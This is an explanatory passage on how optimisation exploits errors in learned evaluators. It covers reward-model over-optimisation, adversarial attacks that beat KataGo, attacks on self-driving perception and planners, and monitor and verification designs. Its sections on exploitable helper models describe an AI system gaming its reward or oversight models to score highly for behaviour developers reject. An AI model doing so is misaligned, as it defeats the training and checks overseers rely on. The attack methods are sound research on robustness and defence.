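1. Propose a number of options, such as plans, moves or draft answers.
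2. Run the evaluator on each one.
3. Carry out the option with the highest score.

Anyone can inspect these steps and confirm that the program follows them. But the last step favours options that the evaluator overrates, so even a search that runs correctly can increase the effect of the evaluator's errors.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. A plan picked at random is as likely to be underrated as overrated, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error. That error is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or about 3.9 with 10,000 plans. The average grows slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln n) for n plans.

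Errors like these make the planner overestimate the plan it picks, but searching is still worthwhile if the plans differ in quality. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best score among 100 plans then averages about 3.5, of which half is real value and half is error. The planner therefore gets about 1.8 on average, while a random choice would average 0.

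Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator and scores 10, although its true value is −50. Ordinary plans almost never score that high, so the planner picks such a plan whenever the candidates include one.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a flawed plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.3 |
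| 1,000 | 9.5% | −2.7 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −31 |

As search increases, the result improves at first and then gets much worse, even though the evaluator's best score keeps rising. A developer who watches only the scores would wrongly conclude that the results were still improving.

A planner that follows the evaluator's gradient can reach a flawed option without waiting for one to turn up by chance. In the cat-and-dog example, a random search would match the gradient search only if it guessed the right direction for all 3,072 inputs at once, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^925.

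### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models often use a learned evaluator called a reward model. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They can then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can instead generate n answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n.

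Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimised answers against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

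For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's flaws take over. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Choosing the best of 100 answers gives d ≈ 1.9, and choosing the best of 10,000 gives only d ≈ 2.9, so best-of-n applies pressure slowly. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

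Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. The experiment may understate the problem, because the gold model is also a neural network and may share some of the smaller models' errors.

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) found that this practically eliminated the decline under best-of-n. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that it helped but did not solve the problem, because all the reward models shared some errors, as image classifiers do when adversarial examples transfer between them.

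Developers can also train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still declined when this training moved the model too far from its starting point. Removing the separate reward model therefore did not remove the errors that came from fitting a model to a limited set of comparisons.

### Planners that exploit learned world models

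A robot's planner also has to predict what its actions will do. It can use a world model, a trained network f that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that should end close to the goal:

minimise over a₁, …, a_H: ‖ẑ_{H+1} − z_goal‖²,  where ẑ_{t+1} = f(ẑ_t, a_t).

Here ẑ is a list of numbers that represents the predicted scene, and H is the number of steps. The planner can use the gradient through all the predictions to adjust the actions, much as an attacker adjusts pixels.

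A planner that searches using a world model trained on recorded demonstrations can propose actions unlike any in the recordings, and so reach states where the model predicts badly. Small errors also accumulate, because each prediction is the input to the next. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that in a task called PushT, such a model's errors were larger on the planner's actions than on the recorded ones.

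The researchers retrained the model on states and actions that they had altered slightly, using FGSM to make its predictions as wrong as possible. They also compared gradient planning with the cross-entropy method, which tries many random action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal when it planned once and carried out the whole plan.

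| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Gradient planning, retrained model | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 54% | 82% | 78% |
| PointMaze | 24% | 70% | 90% |
| Wall | 10% | 34% | 32% |

(The original model's developers had reported 74% for the last entry, which Parthasarathy and colleagues could not reproduce.)

Replanning from the real state after each stretch of movement also helped, because errors had less time to accumulate. With replanning, gradient planning succeeded in 68% to 80% of attempts on the original model and 92% to 94% on the retrained one.

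These results don't show how much of the original failure came from the planner exploiting the model's errors. The researchers suggest that gradient searches also got stuck because the predicted distance to the goal changed too irregularly as the actions changed. Retraining made that distance change more smoothly, which would have helped even if the planner had never found a false shortcut. The team also tried a more direct remedy. They ran the planner, used a simulator to find where its actions really led, and trained the model on the results. This made little difference without replanning. Success went from 54% to 52% on PushT, from 24% to 14% on PointMaze and from 10% to 18% on Wall.

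Other methods discourage the planner from entering situations unlike the model's training data. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, lists several, including MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. The penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong, and it can also rule out good plans that are unfamiliar.

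In Parmar's own experiment, an outside attacker alters one observation. In one world model, the resulting error after one step was 2.26 times as large as in a version without memory, but in another design it was 0.65 times as large. Whether a world model amplifies a bad observation therefore depends on its design.

### KataGo, a Go program with exact rules

Go avoids most of these complications. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

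KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, receives the exact position of every stone, and its code applies the rules to compute the position after each move, so it needs neither learned perception nor a learned world model. The learned part is a neural network with two main outputs: the policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value, which estimates the chance of winning.

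A written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. From each position already in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(a) is its policy probability, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had few tries. When the search reaches a new position, it gets a value from the network and updates the averages along the path. Each such pass is a visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo normally plays the move it has tried most often.

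In ordinary play, this makes KataGo stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The head start was worth about 18 points. Shin said before the match that people can't beat AI in an even game, Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

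### How a weaker program beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's parameters.

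An untrained program would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to stronger versions as it improved, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

Their first attacking program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and at that point the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. The researchers then added an explicit rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

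A new attacker trained against the protected version found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the version without the passing rule when that version used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

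More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of games at a million visits per move and 72% at 10 million, with only 50 games played at each setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, so even 10 million visits could not cover every sequence of three moves. The search has to concentrate on moves the network rates highly, and if the network evaluates the ring wrongly in all the resulting positions, averaging their values doesn't correct the mistake.

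The attacker is generally a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's *Human games* page. The attacker beats KataGo only by leading the game into positions that KataGo misjudges.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. On a public Go server, Pelrine beat a KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, a far stronger player, had to receive a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means, though against a later version.

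Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. People who adapted the strategy as they played have beaten both programs and several others.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that its network learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when the group closes into a ring. Wu notes in the discussion *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo handles similar problems correctly when no large ring is present. A short written procedure can count any group's liberties correctly by marking each point so that it isn't counted twice. But nobody has written an exact, fast procedure for judging whether a surrounded group will survive, let alone who will win the game, so KataGo still needs a learned evaluation.

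### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

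Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence, each time with newly trained attackers:

- For KataGo's own defence, they attacked later networks that had trained for longer on ring positions.
- In iterated adversarial training, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker.
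- They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They trained this program from scratch on its own games, and it reached about the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

The table shows how often the best ring attack won.

| Network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
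|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network did better with more search, losing only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary. But it had a new weakness that didn't involve a ring: another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing a stone.

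After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, given enough search. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended network. Using a new kind of ring, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defences therefore made attacks require more computation and sometimes made them less reliable. To a human player, the different rings look similar and are about equally easy to defend against, but training on some did not teach the network to handle the rest.

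The result for the vision transformer suggests that the convolutional design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little chance to learn from an opponent that evaluates rings correctly. They have not tested this directly.

A hybrid of the two designs has given more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the ring attack worked in positions from 24 existing games. It worked 70.44% of the time against a convolutional network and 23.91% of the time against the hybrid. But both were small networks trained on human games, and nobody trained a new attacker against the hybrid. KataGo's own defence had also looked strong until someone trained a new attacker against it.

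### Is a planner its own adversary?

KataGo lost to an opponent that deliberately looked for its errors. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system's own planner would also deliberately look for errors in its learned evaluator.

Those who expect planners to exploit their evaluators' errors argue that this requires no malice, because any search for high scores favours plans that the evaluator overrates, and a better search finds more of them. On this view, making the planner more capable without also making the evaluator more robust is dangerous, even if the evaluator is accurate on ordinary plans.

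Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others reply that a sensible agent would not search this way. An agent controls how it plans, and if it knows its judgment can fail, it has good reason to avoid situations that would exploit the failure. Similarly, a person who wants to know the truth wouldn't ask for the most persuasive book that anyone could write, because the book might be convincing and wrong. An agent that considers every possible plan also has to protect its evaluator against its own search, which wastes effort.

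They add that an agent need not learn to seek a high score from its evaluator. Suppose the evaluator would score counterfeiting money highly, but the agent never does it in training. The agent never receives that score, so training has not taught it to seek counterfeit money. It may instead learn to do the jobs that did receive high scores.

Their opponents answer that leaving out plans only helps if the agent leaves out the ones that fool its evaluator. A planner with limited time will miss many plans, but there is no reason why it should miss exactly those. And if developers train the agent with the evaluator's gradient, the agent learns about what the evaluator rates highly as well as about the task. An agent trained by an evaluator that overrates blue diamonds might learn to value blueness and paint diamonds blue if given paint.

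The two sides are partly discussing different designs. A search procedure written by developers, which ranks options by score and takes the highest, does what the first group describes. Developers can limit the search, for example to fewer options or to options close to familiar ones, but they have to choose the limit, and the procedure won't detect if it is wrong. Turner and Pope mostly have in mind agents that learn how to plan. Whether such agents would learn the necessary caution is an open question.

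KataGo offers some evidence for both sides. Its search used the flawed evaluator throughout an enormous number of training games without exposing the problem with rings, so powerful search doesn't automatically find every flaw. This was probably because both players in those games misjudged rings in the same way, and neither rated attacking one as worthwhile. But the search also didn't steer KataGo away from rings. Once an opponent encouraged them, KataGo kept choosing disastrous moves because its network rated the resulting positions as winning.

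### Exploitable helper models

FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit whose researchers worked on the KataGo attacks, applied the same concern to the training of advanced AI in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making a powerful AI system safe use other trained models, such as reward models, to help train or check it. If the system can exploit errors in these models, it may earn high scores for behaviour its developers would reject.

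The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether training rewards it for doing so. FAR AI rates the risk as high for reward models, because training maximises their score. It rates imitation of human demonstrations as less risky, because training doesn't reward the main system for unusual outputs that score well. The risk is also lower for tools that only inspect a finished system, although developers who keep adjusting training until the tool reports no problem are also optimising against it. These ratings are FAR AI's judgment rather than measurements.

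Some researchers object that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model, because developers can keep collecting human judgments while the main system trains. If the system starts to exploit an error in the reward model, people mark down the bad answers and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model only has to be accurate on the kinds of answers the system currently gives, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model makes that easier. Developers can therefore make up for poor robustness with more human feedback. These researchers also consider such exploitation fairly harmless, since it would appear early, make the product worse and give companies a commercial reason to fix it.

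The other side doubts that people can supply corrections fast enough. If each correction fixes only one narrow error, the number needed could become enormous. People may also not recognise bad answers once the tasks exceed their abilities. Rewarding harmful behaviour, even temporarily, might strengthen it in ways that later corrections don't undo.

The main dispute is therefore over how far each correction generalises. The nine rounds of KataGo training are discouraging, because learning to beat one ring attack did not protect the network from the next. But they were a harder test than ordinary RLHF. Each attacker trained for a long time solely to beat a fixed opponent, whereas developers can stop optimising against a reward model and update it whenever they like. RLHF has also worked well enough to become a standard way of training language models.

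FAR AI estimates only a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. It therefore favours safety methods that still work when helper models have exploitable errors. It also worries more about a vulnerable helper than a vulnerable main system, because a main system with the right aims could perhaps repair its own weaknesses, while a faulty helper could give it the wrong aims.

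## Explicit planners and safety monitors fed by learned perception

Unlike KataGo, a self-driving car's planner doesn't have to rely on a learned evaluator. Stopping distances and lane widths are matters of geometry, so engineers can write the planner by hand, including the part that scores its options. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that industrial self-driving systems generally use programmed logic of this kind to choose their manoeuvres. Some other systems use a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. A hand-written planner still receives a learned state estimate, and the hand-written parts of the system can either compensate for errors in that estimate or make them worse.

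### One error on its way through the car

Suppose a car's detector misses a stop sign in one camera frame. The error goes first to the tracker, which typically starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the open-source driving program Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research system uses H = 4 and R = 40. With either setting, a single miss doesn't make the tracker drop a sign it is already following.

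Repeated misses matter more, and their effect rises steeply with the miss rate. If an attack has a 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, six misses in a row take an average of 2.6 seconds to occur, and 40 in a row take about three years. At 98%, the averages are 0.3 and 3.1 seconds. Once the tracker has dropped the sign, its requirement for four detections in a row helps the attacker. At a miss rate of 60%, four in a row take an average of 3.2 seconds to occur, and a car at 35 mph travels about 50 metres in that time.

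Errors in position can grow on their way to the planner. The tracker calculates an object's speed from its changes in position, so a false sideways shift of 0.1 metres between two frames looks like a speed of 2 metres per second. If the prediction software extends that movement for two seconds, it places the object 4 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane. Trackers average over several frames to limit this effect. Ju and colleagues designed camouflage that overcame the averaging by shifting the car's apparent position further in every frame.

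A tracker can also treat suspicious detections as faulty measurements. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) does this with small drones, modeling the errors an attacker causes as sporadic and spurious readings.

A badly chosen rule can turn a minor error into a serious one. Jha and colleagues point out that in the Uber crash in Tempe, whenever the detector changed the pedestrian's label, a written rule made the car's software stop using her earlier positions to predict her path.

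Brief errors have little effect at the last stage, control, because a car is heavy. Braking at 6 m/s² for a single frame slows it by only 0.3 m/s.

### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Most research on attacks measures only how often the detector fails. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that caused failures of the whole vehicle. It covers 21 papers, filtered from 9,748 search results by venue and relevance.

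Wang and colleagues tested whether well-known sticker attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with the stickers, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four common detectors missed them. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign and deleted detections at the measured rates. The car had a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and conventional controllers. The stickers hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector, but the simulated car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

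The attacks mostly worked at distances where hiding the sign would not keep the car from stopping. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack has to make the tracker lose the sign before the car gets that close. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The highest success rate, 71%, is also misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either.

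Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus the search on distances from which the car could still stop, and corrected the mix of sign sizes. As a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign doubles in apparent size between 40 and 20 metres, and doubles again between 20 and 10 metres, in half the number of frames. The number of frames in which the sign has size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had weighted every size equally, which overemphasized close-up views.

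The table shows how often the car ran the sign, with ten runs for each figure.

| Detector | Speed | Original stickers | Redesigned stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The original attacks therefore failed more because they were poorly targeted than because the car was robust. The 0% results also depended on the test setup. When the researchers varied the tracker's settings and the braking strength, one original attack succeeded in 18% of runs on average, and its redesigned version succeeded in about 98%. With T-shirts designed to hide pedestrians, even the original attack caused collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned one did so in 82%.

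The simulator also deleted detections independently in each frame. Consecutive frames look alike, so real misses probably come in longer runs, and the tracker would lose the sign more easily. However, the redesigned attacks used knowledge of the detector that an attacker may not have. The stickers that rarely worked on four commercial cars were designed against detectors other than the cars' own.

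### Tiny errors that make a planner crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest perception errors that would cause a crash. They edited the detector's output directly instead of altering images, either deleting cars from some frames or shifting and rotating detected cars.

Their search works like this:

1. Delete one car for the whole drive, and repeat for every car, to find those whose absence causes a collision.
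2. Shorten the period in which that car is missing, by repeated halving, until the collision only just happens.
3. Restore more of the missing detections at random, add small errors in position and angle, and keep each change that improves the perception score without preventing the collision.

The score, a standard one for driving data, combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their positions and other properties. A perfect detector scores 1. The researchers tested two hand-written planners, one that solves an optimisation problem and one that uses a formula for following other cars. They had tuned the system so that 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any of the five test scenarios.

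The search found collisions in all five. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision, even though the perception score was 0.98. Simple lane following was harder to disrupt. The best-scoring errors there, on one measure, included 63 missed detections out of 473 and an average position error of 55 centimetres. Most of the errors in the study scored better than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded drives.

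These errors resemble adversarial examples, although the planners contain no neural networks. A planner must turn a continuous estimate into a choice between going and waiting, and near the threshold, a few centimetres can change the choice. The failures were also isolated, since small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash while the score stayed high. This suggests the failures are rare in ordinary driving, but Sadeghi and colleagues note that nobody can compute their total probability. The study also did not show that an attacker could produce such a precise sequence of errors by altering what a camera sees.

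### Planners that stop for roadside boxes

A hand-written planner can also fail when perception is perfect. Wan and colleagues looked for harmless roadside objects that would make a car stop unnecessarily, and found a clear example in Apollo.

To decide whether a lane is passable, Apollo starts with the lane's left and right edges. For each stationary object, it adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres and moves the edge inwards if the buffer reaches into the lane. If the remaining gap is narrower than the car, it treats the lane as blocked. Now suppose someone leaves a cardboard box just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide. The remaining gap is

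2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres,

and the car is 2.11 metres wide. On a single-lane road it stops permanently, although the lane is empty. The boxes can be up to 5 metres apart along the road.

Wan and colleagues found such flaws with an automated search through the planner's source code. The search moved objects and measured how close the program was to a decision to stop, for example by comparing the remaining gap with the width of the car. It used this measurement to choose which way to move the objects next, much as an attacker uses a gradient to choose which way to change a pixel. It also kept every object within the traffic rules and out of the car's way, so any stop had to be a mistake.

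The search found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could cause a permanent stop, one could keep the car from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Some were errors of judgment by careful engineers. For example, a buffer of 0.4 metres is a sensible precaution on a wide road.

Once someone has found such a flaw, though, its cause is easy to see and the fix can be as precise as changing one number, which would not correct a detector's blind spot. A buffer of 0.29 metres, for example, would let the car through, and an engineer can calculate how much closer it would then pass to other objects.

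### Combining several sensors

Cameras, radar and lidar measure different things, so an error in one won't necessarily appear in the others. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss it in only one frame out of a million. But if fog is too thick for either sensor to work in one frame out of 10,000, joint failures are about 100 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent.

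Jha and colleagues find it plausible that different kinds of sensors fail independently, but they see no reason to expect this of several networks that interpret the same images.

The system also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If either sensor alone can trigger braking, an attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle, but only one to cause a needless stop. If both sensors must agree, an attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling just one. The NTSB's account of the Philadelphia crash suggests that the Mach-E may have followed something like this second rule.

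An attack can also defeat several sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for the shape of a solid object that both a camera network and a lidar network would fail to detect. Shape affects both the camera image and the laser echoes, so one search can work against both networks. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against fusion software from open-source driving systems. In a simulator, a car controlled by one of these systems hit the object on every run. Fusion makes attacks harder, but sensors that observe the same object can share a weakness.

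### Checking the model of the world

Engineers can add a monitor that overrides dangerous actions, instead of trusting the detector. The monitor needs a model of the world, and Jha and colleagues compare two ways to provide it.

An independent monitor uses its own simple sensors, such as the radar in automatic emergency braking. It can be built with conventional software, but it has no access to the car's plan and may work against it. If the planner steers wide to give a cyclist room, a lane-keeping monitor might steer the car back towards the cyclist. An integrated monitor evaluates the whole plan several steps ahead, which requires a model about as detailed as the planner's own. Jha and colleagues prefer integrated monitors, so they concentrate on making the model trustworthy.

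Explicit planners and safety monitors can use an inexact model of the world as long as every action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world. The reverse need not hold. For example, the model can include pedestrians who aren't there, as long as it includes every real one.

To maintain such a model, they reverse the usual flow of information. The model predicts what each sensor should report next, and the sensor returns only the difference between the prediction and its reading. Suppose a van is 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. The model predicts that the van will be 29.75 metres away a twentieth of a second later. A report of 29.8 metres leads to a small correction. If the detector instead reports a bicycle, because it now detects a picture of one painted on the van's rear doors, the difference is large and the system investigates before it changes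 the model. A second level of software might keep the van in the model because bicycles aren't allowed on this road.

The response to a large difference depends on its pattern:

- If one sensor disagrees briefly, the system ignores it for a few frames and relies on the others.
- If low sun is dazzling the cameras, the car might change lanes to drive in the shade of a truck.
- If fog hides the lane markings, the system might infer the lanes from the movements of other cars, which radar can still follow.
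- If many sensors disagree with the model, the model is probably wrong and the system rebuilds it.

The software can also add objects that might be there. If a truck blocks the view, the software places a possible vehicle behind it so that the planner avoids paths that would be dangerous if the vehicle were real.

This design would have kept the Tempe pedestrian's history when her label changed, but it can miss errors that are consistent from frame to frame. If the detector misses every red car, the model contains no red cars and predicts none, so every frame matches its prediction. Jha and colleagues propose a few million miles of simulated driving to find such faults. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by causing small, consistent errors. The moving camouflage and the 6-centimetre errors in the left turn might both be too small to trigger the alarm. The proposal is also purely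 conceptual and includes no experiment measuring how often the alarm would fail.

In the 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby give up some of the simplicity of Rushby's earlier work. They accept that a monitor often needs learned perception itself, for instance to see other vehicles. They propose layers, in which a simpler or different system guards each monitor and the last one is conventional software. They argue that the whole system can then be dependable even if nobody trusts the learned parts very much. But the conventional layer still has to perceive something, and it can't guard against anything it can't perceive.

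### When the car should not trust itself

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe action to take. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can stop. Stopping works less well for a car, because a stationary car on a motorway exit is a hazard. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that was delayed for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed that it had perceived its surroundings correctly, so the planner was a likely cause, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

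Frequent false alarms would make any fallback impractical. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000 would interrupt the drive about every eight minutes. If engineers raise the threshold, the monitor will miss more real faults.

To abstain, the system must also detect when it can't handle an input reliably. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, argues that AI systems must recognise when an object is unfamiliar rather than mistake it for a familiar one, according to the Future of Life Institute. Dietterich thinks this requires replacing or greatly changing the usual way of training classifiers, which teaches them only to tell known categories apart.

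### GUARDIAN

A planner does not need an alarm if it is given a limit on the error in its estimate, like the car that allows for a three-metre GPS error. Researchers call a guarantee based on such a limit a perception contract, according to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Finding a limit that holds under attack is the hard part.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, compute the limit afresh for every image. Their system, developed at MIT, assumes that an attacker has changed each value in the image by at most ε. At every step it does the following:

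1. A network verification program calculates the highest and lowest state estimates that the network could produce from any image within ε of the one received.
2. The system widens this range by the largest error the network makes without an attack. The true state must now lie inside the range.
3. A filter checks whether the planned action is safe from every state in the range.
4. If it is, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the best worst case.

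In symbols, the substitute action is the u that solves

maximise over u: min over s in the range of V( next state from s after u ).

V is a function that the engineers compute in advance by working backwards from the unsafe states. It is zero or more wherever some sequence of actions can keep the vehicle safe, even under the worst disturbances allowed. (The full formula also takes the minimum over those disturbances.)

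Suppose an aircraft is taxiing on a runway whose edge is 10 metres from the centre line. The network estimates that the aircraft is 6 metres left of the line, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 9 metres left. A gentle correction might be enough at 6 metres but not at 9, so the filter commands a sharper turn to the right.

Rober and colleagues tested the system on a simulated aircraft like this one, using the runway network that Katz and colleagues had verified earlier. A PGD attack with ε = 0.021 drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the protected aircraft stayed on it. Each step took about 0.03 seconds on a desktop computer, well within the 0.1 seconds available. They also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the range at each step, and all stayed on the runway.

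For about 3 metres of the journey, the range included positions beyond the runway's edge. The aircraft remained safe because a full right turn was the correct response to every dangerous position in the range. The proof relies on one turn being correct for all such positions. If the range includes positions near both the left and right edges, no single turn is safe for both, and the guarantee no longer holds.

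This method has the advantage of being cautious only where the network is sensitive. In a comparison on a simple one-dimensional system, a filter that assumed the same maximum error everywhere stayed unnecessarily far from both boundaries, while Rober and colleagues' filter did so only near the boundary where small perturbations had a large effect.

The test was much simpler than driving a real car. The images measured 8 by 16 pixels, and the state consisted of three numbers. Computing V usually means dividing the possible states into a grid. With 100 values for each number, a state of three numbers needs a million cells, and a state of six needs a trillion. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker stays within ε, which a sticker on a sign exceeds, and if the assumed limit on the network's ordinary errors is correct in every condition the vehicle will meet.

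Pedestrian detection poses a further problem because, with an ordinary detector, the range would include both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" on nearly every image, and the filter would keep the car stationary. Runtime verification can turn a robust network into a safe system, but it can't make up for a lack of robustness.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this style of reasoning to AI systems in general. David Dalrymple wrote it with 16 colleagues, including Christian Szegedy, who led the paper that named adversarial examples. They propose three components: a mathematical world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to show that the system's outputs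 satisfy the specification.

The proof holds relative to the world model, so it matters what that model assumes about sensing. The rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposes for self-driving cars provide a simple example. One of them concerns pedestrians. If the car accelerates for a short reaction time and then brakes, it must still stop at least 50 centimetres away. Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s². It needs

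10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 11² / (2 × 5) + 0.5 = 17.85 metres.

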